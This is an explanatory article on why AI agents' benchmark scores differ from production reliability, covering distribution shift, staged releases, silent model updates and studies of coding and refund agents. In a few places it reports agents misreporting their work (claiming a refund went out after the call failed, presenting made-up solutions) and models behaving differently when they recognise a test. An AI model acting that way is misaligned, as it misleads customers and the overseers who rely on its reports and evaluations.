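# From benchmark results to production reliability for AI agents: distribution shift, shadow mode, incident feedback, gates and licences

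## Benchmarks, production and the steps of a release

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the conversation, such as a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and trace faults in online services. Before a release, developers usually run the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Production is live use, where the agent's actions affect real users or systems. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that the agent will work well in production, because the tasks, tools, people and standards of success there differ from those in the test. Developers therefore collect more evidence, both before and after they let the agent act in production.

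### Model, harness and tools

A language model produces only text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into actions, and it contains the prompts, tools, memory, permissions and retry rules. For example, when the model writes a request to look up an order, the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model ends the task or the harness stops it.

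Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of model and harness together. (This harness is separate from an evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests and adds up the grades.) The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness and how the test is written and graded. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, and 95% after the grading and task descriptions were fixed and the model was moved to a less restrictive harness. The guide doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the 53-point difference does not measure the harness alone.

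In production, the system also includes data, tools, memory and human oversight, according to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They describe a failure in which no single part looks broken: a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

An agent can become a new version without a change to its model. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, the baseline for a release can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how the bank Nubank gives separate version numbers to an agent's instructions, procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory. A developer who edits one paragraph of refund policy has made a new agent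 for testing purposes, and Pan and colleagues would have the developer retest whatever the edit affects. The candidate is the new version under consideration, and the incumbent is the system or person now doing the work.

### A refund agent and one of its cases

In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent handles 20,000 cases a day. It has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and message customers. The shop's engineers test each candidate version of the agent on a suite of 500 tasks.

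A suite of that size is realistic. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent at Meta whose benchmark has about 520 questions, and looks for ways to use only 200 because a full run is expensive. A new team can start with far fewer; Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Live volume is much larger. At 20,000 cases a day, an agent handles 500 cases in 36 minutes, and each percentage point of failure means 200 failed cases a day.

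One case might run as follows.

1. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. The harness puts her message into the model's input, together with the shop's refund policy and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a call to the order lookup. The harness checks that the order belongs to this customer, runs the call and returns the record: a kettle for €38 and a toaster for €45, delivered nine days ago, paid by card.
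3. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days, and it requires the customer's explicit agreement before any money moves. The agent sends her a message that offers to return €38 to her card.
4. She agrees.
5. The model writes a refund call for €38. The payment system is slow to answer, so the harness records a timeout and, following its retry rule, sends the call again.
6. The payment system confirms. The agent tells the customer that €38 is on its way, and the case closes.

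The agent's trajectory on this task is the full sequence of observations, actions and results. The outcome is the state of the shop's records and the customer's bank account at the end. It is separate from the trajectory, because an agent can report a refund that never happened.

Step 5 is the dangerous one because whether the customer receives €38 or €76 depends on how the refund tool was built, not on the model. Gupta and colleagues advise engineers to make every such tool idempotent, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect, because agents retry calls after a failure or an unclear result. If the shop's test database always responds immediately, all 500 tasks can pass without any retries.

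### How runs become a score

*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of AI benchmarks, adopts a definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, where a research community takes the combination to represent some task or ability. A benchmark for agents also needs an environment for the agent to act in.

The best-known public counterpart of the refund suite is *τ-bench* (tau-bench), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Its retail part has 115 tasks, a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both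 amounts. The agent can't see her instructions, so it must learn these details by talking to her.

Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together permit only one final state of the database. A program compares the database at the end of the run with that state and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It then checks whether the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64, and again gives 1 or 0. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a run passes only if both are 1.

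The kettle case becomes a test task in the same way. The engineers supply a database containing the order, instructions for a simulated customer, and an answer key with one refund of €38 and no other change. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs on a task, its success rate on that task is *c*/*n*. The benchmark score is the average of these rates over the 500 tasks.

That average leaves out much of what happens in a run. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, because an agent could issue the return without asking the customer first. An agent that skipped steps 3 and 4 of the kettle case would leave the database in the same state, and it would pass if it mentioned the €38 afterwards. The answer key can also be wrong. For the 2026 edition of the benchmark, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* fixes incorrect expected actions and ambiguous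 tasks in the older retail, airline and telecom parts. Many of these corrections came from outside audits.

The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two refund agents both score 90% on 500 tasks. The first has a 90% chance of passing each task on any run, while the second always passes the same 450 and always fails the other 50. The shop could identify those 50 kinds of case and send them to human staff, but it can't predict which customers will be affected by the first agent's random failures. To distinguish such agents, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. With *k* = 8, the first agent scores 0.9^8, or 43%, and the second still scores 90%. In their 2024 experiments, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only about 25% on eight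 out of eight. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Sierra reports about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer in its comparison of text with voice, but it is still necessary to report consistency along with the average.

A benchmark score can also be read in two ways. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. A shop that reads its score as a forecast is estimating generalized accuracy. That estimate has a wider margin of error because the 500 tasks are only a sample from the population. Live cases may not resemble that population at all. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases and conditions on which a system was tested and those it meets in use.

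### The usual order of a release

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. It puts the possible tests in order: static data, replay, sandbox, shadow mode, canary. Each step adds more of the live system, more interaction or more risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same sequence for controllers that learn by trial and error. The sequence below is for the refund agent, with full operation and incident review added at the end.

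| Step | What happens | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | The candidate works through the 500 tasks in a test environment. | Engineers can compare versions on identical tasks, as often as they like, at no risk to customers. |
| Replay or simulation | In replay, the candidate runs on recorded production cases. In tool simulation, generated or recorded results answer its tool calls in place of the real systems. | Recorded cases bring in the real mix of requests, and simulated tools let the candidate attempt a refund without moving money. |
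| Shadow mode | The candidate runs on live cases, and the harness records its outputs and actions but gives them no effect. | The cases are today's, and their outcomes are still unknown. |
| Canary release | The candidate acts on a small share of live cases, for example 1%, or 200 a day. | Customers and payment systems now respond to what the candidate itself does. |
| Full operation | The candidate handles all 20,000 cases a day. | Rare failures become visible: one that strikes once in 10,000 cases turns up about twice a day, against once in 50 days in the canary. |
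| Incident review | Staff reconstruct what went wrong and why. | Causes of actual harm become tests for the next candidate. |

Canary releases are named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The time limit matters because someone has to look at the results and decide whether to release the change more widely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) pairs the canary with automatic triggers that restore the old version, for instance when the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal.

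An incident is an event in which an agent's operation caused harm, such as a kettle refund that goes out twice. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a second refund that a clerk notices and stops. Calculating an incident rate requires the exposure, which is the number of cases or hours in which an incident could have occurred. Three double refunds in a week are about two per 100,000 cases in full operation but about two per 1,000 in the 1% canary, a rate a hundred times higher. Pan and colleagues observe that records of AI failures rarely include exposure.

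Not every release process includes every step. Gupta and colleagues describe a shorter path at Nubank, where a candidate that does well offline on real or simulated conversations moves to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* reports a staged path from one author, Ponduru, that goes from replay and a sandbox to a canary, an independent review and wider release, with no shadow step. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow deployment for high-risk uses. These approaches probably differ partly because the systems do. A controller in shadow mode can log the action it would have taken at each moment, but a customer in conversation sees and answers only the current version's messages.

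Zhao and colleagues say a claim about an agent may go no higher than the highest rung of their ladder on which the agent has been tested. In their grading, replay uses realistic cases but keeps the benefit of hindsight, and a shadow trial can show that people use a system but not that results improved. To show improvement, they require a canary or another controlled comparison in production. Few systems in their field have reached that stage. Of the 22 they audited, 14 only advised a human, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could change the system under repair. Neither of those two had controlled evidence of its results in production. Controlled testing is further along in customer service, where Nubank has run A/B tests on five agents.

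A system still needs evaluation once it is in full operation. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers the computer systems that run large language models, treats live traffic after deployment as a benchmark, because no recorded workload fully matches it and users keep changing what they do.

### Gate, licence and the question of inference

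A gate is a test or review that a candidate must pass before it is released. A licence is permission to operate within a stated scope, subject to ongoing conditions, and whoever grants it can suspend or withdraw it.

Both decisions depend on inferring from evidence how the agent will perform in live operation. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a synthesis of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) warns against treating a benchmark score as proof that an agent is ready for release. Pan and colleagues ask anyone who claims reliability to define failure, state the operating conditions under which the claim holds, and provide evidence for it. What can the shop infer about its next 20,000 customers from a score on 500 tasks, a month of replayed cases, a week in shadow mode, or a canary release without complaints?

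## How production comes to differ from the benchmark

A score on 500 test tasks would predict performance on the next 20,000 live cases well if live cases unfolded the way test cases do. They can differ at several points, and a formula for the probability of a trajectory shows where.

### The probability of a trajectory

Let s₀ be the state in which a case begins: the customer, what she wants, and the contents of the shop's records. Let hₜ be the history that the agent can see before step t, which includes its instructions and everything it has read and done so far. The agent takes an action aₜ, and a tool or the customer answers with oₜ. The probability of the whole trajectory τ is

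p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ ( π(aₜ | hₜ) × e(oₜ | s₀, hₜ, aₜ) )

where ∏ₜ is an instruction to multiply the terms for all steps together. Here π is the probability that the agent (model and harness together) chooses that action, and e is the probability that the environment answers in that way.

In the kettle case, p(s₀) is the chance that a customer reports a cracked lid nine days after delivery. At step 2, π is the chance that the agent looks up the order. At step 5, e is the chance that the payment system times out. With a test database that always responds immediately, the chance of a timeout is zero, so the trajectory with two refunds also has zero probability.

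A success rate is the score r(τ) averaged over trajectories, Σ p(τ) × r(τ), so it can differ between test and production if the distribution of starting states p(s₀), the environment e, the agent's policy π or the scoring function r differs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division for agents that learn by trial and error, but splits e into how the environment changes and how the agent perceives it.

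### What can change

The mix of tasks and users, p(s₀), is easy to get wrong because benchmark authors rarely choose tasks by how common they are. Each task needs one checkable answer, so vague and half-finished requests tend to drop out. According to Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an opinion piece for developers, coding benchmarks have the same problem because their tasks come from popular open-source projects with good test suites, while a company's own code may depend on private libraries that the model has never seen. Users in production also word their requests differently. A real version of the kettle message might read "third time now, the lid AGAIN", with no order number and a paragraph about the courier.

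The environment's responses, e, include those of tools, people and other software. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways tools change. A developer can rename a tool without changing what it does, keep the name but change what it does, or reverse the order in which two tools have to run. Tools can also return empty results, results in a new format, or errors. A simulated customer follows its instructions, but a real one may not reply for two days, or may get a refund from the call centre while the agent is still waiting for her answer.

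The agent's own choices, π, change whenever the shop tests with one model or harness and releases with another. According to Microsoft's article, many benchmark harnesses are minimal. A model that does well with a short prompt and few tools may do worse with long instructions and many tools, or the reverse. Wibowo and colleagues point out that lower numerical precision or different hardware can alter the probabilities of actions, even with the same trained parameters. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

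The scoring rule, r, stands outside p(τ), so a benchmark could reproduce live trajectories perfectly and still mislead. Suppose the customer gets her €38 after eleven messages and never shops there again. The database is in the right final state, and the run passes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a system's score as

score = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ a systematic bias, ε random noise, and B the benchmark's validity, which falls as models outgrow the easier items or developers tune their systems to the test. If the shop doubles its suite, it reduces the noise and leaves ξ where it was. This is a theoretical model, but researchers have measured gaps of this kind for coding agents, as the next section describes.

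A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless we know which factor changed. Wibowo and colleagues compared learning methods on published benchmarks and in small grid worlds, and found that their ranking depended on which component had changed. No method was best in every case. Similarly, the refund agent's success with misspelt messages doesn't show how well it handles timeouts.

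### Covariate shift, concept shift and missing support

Statisticians also classify shifts by what can be done about them. Let x be a case, described by the features the shop can record.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input x occurs, while the chance of success on a given x stays the same. For example, customers may write more vague messages in December than in June, while the agent handles a given vague message equally well in both months.

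In concept shift, the chance of success on a given x changes. The shop might shorten its refund period from 30 days to 14 without updating the agent's instructions. A customer who complains on day 20 would then no longer be owed a refund, even though her message and order look the same as before. Lv and colleagues tested this kind of shift by changing a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, updating its description but keeping its interface the same. Models that had learned from worked examples tended to keep using the old factor, while models that had learned by trial and error followed the new description more reliably.

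Support is the set of cases that can occur at all. The benchmark has a gap in support when production contains cases that the benchmark lacks, such as a customer who paid half by gift card when every test order was paid by card. The payment timeout is also a gap in support, but it comes from e, so an engineer who compares only the opening messages of test and live cases will miss it.

### Correcting for a different mix

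Covariate shift has a standard correction called importance weighting. Let bench(x) be the share of case type x in the benchmark and live(x) its share in production. Then

live success rate = Σₓ bench(x) × w(x) × success(x), where w(x) = live(x) / bench(x)

Each test result gets more weight if its type of case is more common in production than in the benchmark, and less if it is rarer. Suppose the refund agent's cases fall into three types.

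| Case type | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of production | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 98% | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Multi-step | 90% | 25% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Ambiguous | 60% | 5% | 25% | 5 |

The benchmark score is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 94.1%. In production, the same agent's success rate is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 85.7%. At 20,000 cases a day, expected failures rise from 1,180 to 2,860, even though the agent's success rate on each type of case is unchanged.

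The mix of cases can also change which candidate scores higher. Suppose a second candidate succeeds on 96% of simple cases, 88% of multi-step cases and 80% of ambiguous ones. It scores 93.2% on the benchmark, so the shop would choose the first candidate. In production, the second would reach 89.2%, with 700 fewer failures a day than the first.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The suite has 350 simple, 125 multi-step and 25 ambiguous tasks. If the engineers run each task once, the standard error (the typical size of chance error) is about 1.0 percentage point for the benchmark score and about 2.6 points for the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate has a larger error because only 25 ambiguous tasks determine a quarter of it. Adding more ambiguous tasks would reduce this error.

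The method also assumes that the 60% success rate holds for ambiguous live cases. If real customers' requests are much more ambiguous than the tasks the engineers wrote, the estimate will be too high even with the right weights.

Reweighting fails when production includes a type of case that the benchmark lacks, a problem called missing support. Suppose 5% of production consists of a type that the engineers never tested, and the three known types make up the other 95% in the same proportions as before. For the new type, bench(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined, and there is no test result to apply it to. The shop can only calculate a range for the live success rate, from 81.4% (0.95 × 85.7%) if the agent fails every new case to 86.4% if it succeeds on all of them. The range is 5 points wide, equal to the untested share, and more runs on the existing tasks won't narrow it. To choose a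 single figure within the range, the shop would have to assume something about the new type, for example that it resembles the ambiguous cases.

Averaging the incumbent agent's logs isn't a sound way to predict a candidate's success. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting estimate severely biased, since another agent produced the trajectories. One could instead weight each trajectory by the product, over all steps, of the candidate's probability for the logged action divided by the incumbent's. But a ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of 117, and a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.005, so a handful of logged cases can determine the whole estimate. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a method that avoids such ratios, describes them as highly unstable for long responses. It adds that users who reach a model through a provider's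 interface often can't obtain the probabilities.

### Errors that carry forward

An agent's mistake enters its history and sometimes the shop's records, and every later step builds on it. If the refund agent mistakes the toaster for the kettle when it reads the order at step 2, it can do everything after that correctly and still wrongly send the customer €45. When a spam filter mislabels an email, by contrast, the mistake doesn't change the next email it receives. Lv and colleagues identify this as the difference between agents and passive models, in which a shift disturbs one input at a time.

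The simplest calculation assumes that an agent has the same chance of success, p, at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the chance of completing t steps as p^t. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50 = 0.605. If a shift lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, its success rate drops to 0.98^50 = 0.364, a loss of 24 points, where a classifier would lose one. Short tasks are affected much less. The kettle case needs about four decisions from the model, so the same shift lowers success from 96% to 92%.

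Sinha and colleagues also solve the formula for task length. An agent with accuracy p per step has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 98% accuracy, that length falls to about 34 steps.

All of these figures assume that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents break each assumption, and the effects go in different directions:

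- An agent that notices and repairs half its errors has an effective accuracy of 99.5% per step, which gives 78% over 50 steps.
- Errors may cluster. If all of them fell in the same 1% of runs, each step would still be right 99% of the time, and 99% of runs would succeed.
- Errors may breed further errors, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts.

Sinha and colleagues tested for the last effect by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then supplying one word per turn and asking for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models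 were affected too, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected. These were 2025 models, and the finding about thinking models probably matters most for agents now in service.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model but that nobody has confirmed it as a law. Its evidence suggests that runs either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. So 60.5% is best used as a baseline for comparing measured results.

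An agent's ability to recover from problems with its tools depends on whether its training included such problems. Lv and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on successful runs only. When a tool's response directed the model to use a different tool, its accuracy was 45 points lower than in the undisturbed setting. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, the model declined to answer in only 0.2% of cases. In the shop, that would mean telling customers that €38 is on its way after the refund call has failed. After the researchers added disturbed runs to the training data, the accuracy drop shrank to 5 points, and the model declined to answer in 99.6% of the cases with no alternative tool. The model was small and the tasks were synthetic map queries and sums, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current commercial agents. But a test suite in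 which every tool works would not reveal the same weakness in any of them.

### A changing model under a stable name

The shift can also happen after release, and the provider may not tell the shop. Most shops rent their model from a provider and request it by name. That name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to the systems they serve. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure. The change may be to the model's parameters, the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the routing of requests between models. All nine providers offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a way to pin a fixed version, and only two published a list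 of which version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one covered by the published safety evaluation.

The clearest example is "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek kept in service through ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, so they weren't silent by the paper's definition, but a company that didn't read the notes would still have missed them. Models with the same name can also behave differently depending on the host, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

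One author scored the scorecard from public documents and ordinary access, and the other audited the evidence. The scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how often behaviour changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for these changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only large jumps.

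The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 services at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether an agent would perform worse. Hourly checks cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method's main limitation is that most services don't return the probabilities it needs. Only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, did.

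Under the rule Pan and colleagues propose, evaluation evidence lapses when a developer makes edits, and also when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers for a new evaluation by providers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Benchmark results move past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears. | Re-evaluate the system in full. |
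| Drift | Responses to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. | Update the documentation. |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing or tool access. | Log and disclose the change within a set period. |

The thresholds are illustrative. Abraham and Bucknall concede that providers could tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere, and they suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

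The capability trigger is also somewhat circular, because someone has to run the benchmark to learn that its result has changed. The shop could instead rerun the 500 tasks when a component change is disclosed or the first-token probabilities jump, since both signals take less work to check than the full benchmark takes to run.

### Customers who adapt

None of these triggers applies when the customers change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how agents fail, notes that agents' actions can change their environment and create feedback loops. Customers are part of that environment, so the cases that arrive tomorrow depend on how the agent behaved today. In the formula, p(s₀) then depends on π.

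Suppose the refund agent pays for broken items under €50 without asking for a photo. At first, 100 customers a day report real breakages and 10 invent them. Then more customers learn that no photo is needed, and false claims rise to 50 a day. In the same month the shop improves its packaging, and real breakages fall to 60. The agent still receives 110 claims a day in much the same words, so a monitor that counts messages by topic shows nothing unusual. But the share of these refunds that the shop owed has dropped from 91% to 55%. The benchmark score does not change, because every simulated customer tells the truth.

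Wibowo and colleagues give an abstract version. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is now mirrored, so the picture still shows "left" in 70% of cases. The starting positions and the camera have both changed, but no one could detect either change from the pictures alone. To detect a similar change, the shop would have to check some claims against the returned goods.

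Adaptation can be harmless or even helpful, as when customers learn to put the order number in their first message. It still limits how well the weighted estimate can predict production results, because the production mix of 40/35/25 came from customers who were dealing with the incumbent. A candidate that handles vague messages well may receive more of them, and the shop can't observe the new mix until customers have got used to the new agent.

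## Measured gaps between benchmark scores and real use

Most measurements of these differences come from coding agents, because their benchmarks are public and developers can inspect the code that agents write. A study is most informative when it changes one factor of the formula and keeps the rest fixed. Researchers have come close to this for the scoring rule and the wording of requests, but studies of the choice of tasks are less well controlled.

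### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task gives an agent a project's code and a report of a problem with it. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on the result. In the real project, a patch arrives as a pull request, and a maintainer (someone who runs the project) decides whether to merge it.

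In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the automated grader's judgements with those of project maintainers on the same patches. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from earlier benchmark runs of five models. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. They didn't know which patches came from AI, although they could sometimes have guessed. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as one the maintainers would have rejected.

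Maintainers can also reject good work, because they are strict or because they disagree with each other. To find out how often, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected rate of 50%. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the automated grader passed about 58% of the average agent's patches, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

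The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as they reject good patches from people. It also relies on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap is substantial even at the lower end.

Some rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a pass. The agents still scored roughly half of what the grader gave them. The maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which made this review easier to pass than a normal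 one.

The two results cover the same tasks and patches and differ only in the scoring rule, r. The refund shop could make the same comparison by asking an experienced clerk to read 100 conversations that passed the benchmark and mark the ones she would have approved.

The main objection is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review and resubmit it. METR raises this objection itself and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the patches. The 24-point gap therefore applies to agents whose first answer is final. That is a fair description of a refund agent, because no one reviews its payments before they go out, but a poor one of a coding agent whose reviewer allows revisions.

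The five models are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found some sign that the gap was growing, by 9.6 points a year. For only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to tell whether the gap has since grown or shrunk.

### Requests as people write them

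In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and tests fixed and changed the request. They took the first message of each session in a public collection of more than 6,000 developer sessions with coding agents, and kept the 718 messages that a person had written and that asked for a definite piece of work. They compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

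The benchmark descriptions contained far more information than real requests did. About the problem itself, 88% of real requests said little beyond stating it, perhaps with a link or a date, compared with 7% of benchmark descriptions. The tone also differed, as 87% of real requests were casual and 94% of benchmark descriptions were formal.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote benchmark descriptions to resemble the real requests:

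1. A language model, GPT-5.4, sorted the sentences of each description by the information they carried. For a bug, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else. For a new feature, they were the request, the motivation, and anything else.
2. The model rephrased the text in a casual style and left code, error messages and file paths alone.
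3. The researchers removed categories until the mix matched the real requests. About three quarters of the tasks kept only the problem statement, and the rest also kept the "anything else" category.

This works only for descriptions that already contain every category. After quality checks, 381 tasks remained, with an average length of 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 for the real requests.

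Seven models attempted both versions of each task three times, using the same simple harness. Every model did worse on the realistic version. Scores fell by 6.4 points on average, with a drop of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

The models' ranking changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the average scores in their results table give a shift of 1.5 points. These results are weak evidence that realistic requests would lead a company to choose a different model.

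The researchers also removed the categories one at a time for four of the models to find out which mattered. Casual wording on its own had no consistent effect. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the "anything else" category lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For new features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear for only one model.

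A request such as "this crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves open whether the program should return an empty result or display an error message. The hidden tests may accept only one of these, even if the user would have been happy with either. Some of the 6.4 points could therefore come from the scoring rule, because the tests enforce a choice that the request no longer mentions. The experiment changes only the starting request, part of p(s₀), but its result also depends on r.

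The agents in this experiment also had to work from a single message, whereas real users can reply. A developer can add that they got an error message instead of an empty result, and a refund agent can ask a customer who writes "my kettle is broken" whether she wants a refund or a replacement. The drop of 6.4 points applies to agents that have to guess. Kim and colleagues also didn't test any of the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may guess better.

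### Tasks that companies need done

Both of these studies used tasks that benchmark authors had already chosen. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead asked seven companies that use agents in their main business what they needed done. They spent about a month with each company, because a company's first description of its task was rarely complete. One company that handles clinical trial data said it wanted Word documents converted into a structured file format. In later meetings, the researchers learned that the work also involved identifying the phase of the trial, extracting the rules that triggered each visit, matching them to fields on a form and checking the limits.

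The researchers and each company then agreed on a part of the work that could stand alone as a test. Where possible, they took the correct answers from the company's past decisions. They revised the grading three or four times per company, and several companies raised their standards as agents improved.

The result was 94 tasks in six fields: human resources, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. In one task, the agent reads 24 CVs and chooses six candidates to interview, and a program compares its choice with the company's shortlist. In another, it searches a catalogue of 2,000 circuit boards for the cheapest combination that meets a list of requirements, some only implied.

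Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. They describe this as a substantial gap between research and production, but the study has no conventional benchmark score for the same tasks, so the result does not measure such a gap. The tasks may be harder than those in other benchmarks.

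A perfect score may not be possible either. In human resources, where no combination scored above 39, two experienced recruiters could choose different shortlists from the same 24 CVs. The study has no human baseline, like METR's human-written patches, to show how often they do. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the written reports and is also the model in the best combination. It agreed with two human experts on 85% and 90% of individual judgements, so any favouritism was probably modest, but the study can't rule it out.

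Comparing products that use the same model is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 54.91 in GitHub Copilot and 39.47 in Claude Code. Each pair has the same tasks, graders and model, so the differences of 11 and 15 points come from the harness, which is part of π. Lu and colleagues repeated the full test only for the best combination, and its overall score varied by less than two points either way.

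Reading the failures also showed that when a procurement task had contradictory requirements, most of the agents' answers gave a made-up solution without mentioning that none existed.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, between December 2025 and January 2026:

- 17 had low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last one.
- 19 left testing to developers, who did it alongside their other work.
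- Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation.
- Three had a structured test set with automated grading, and six more used A/B tests.

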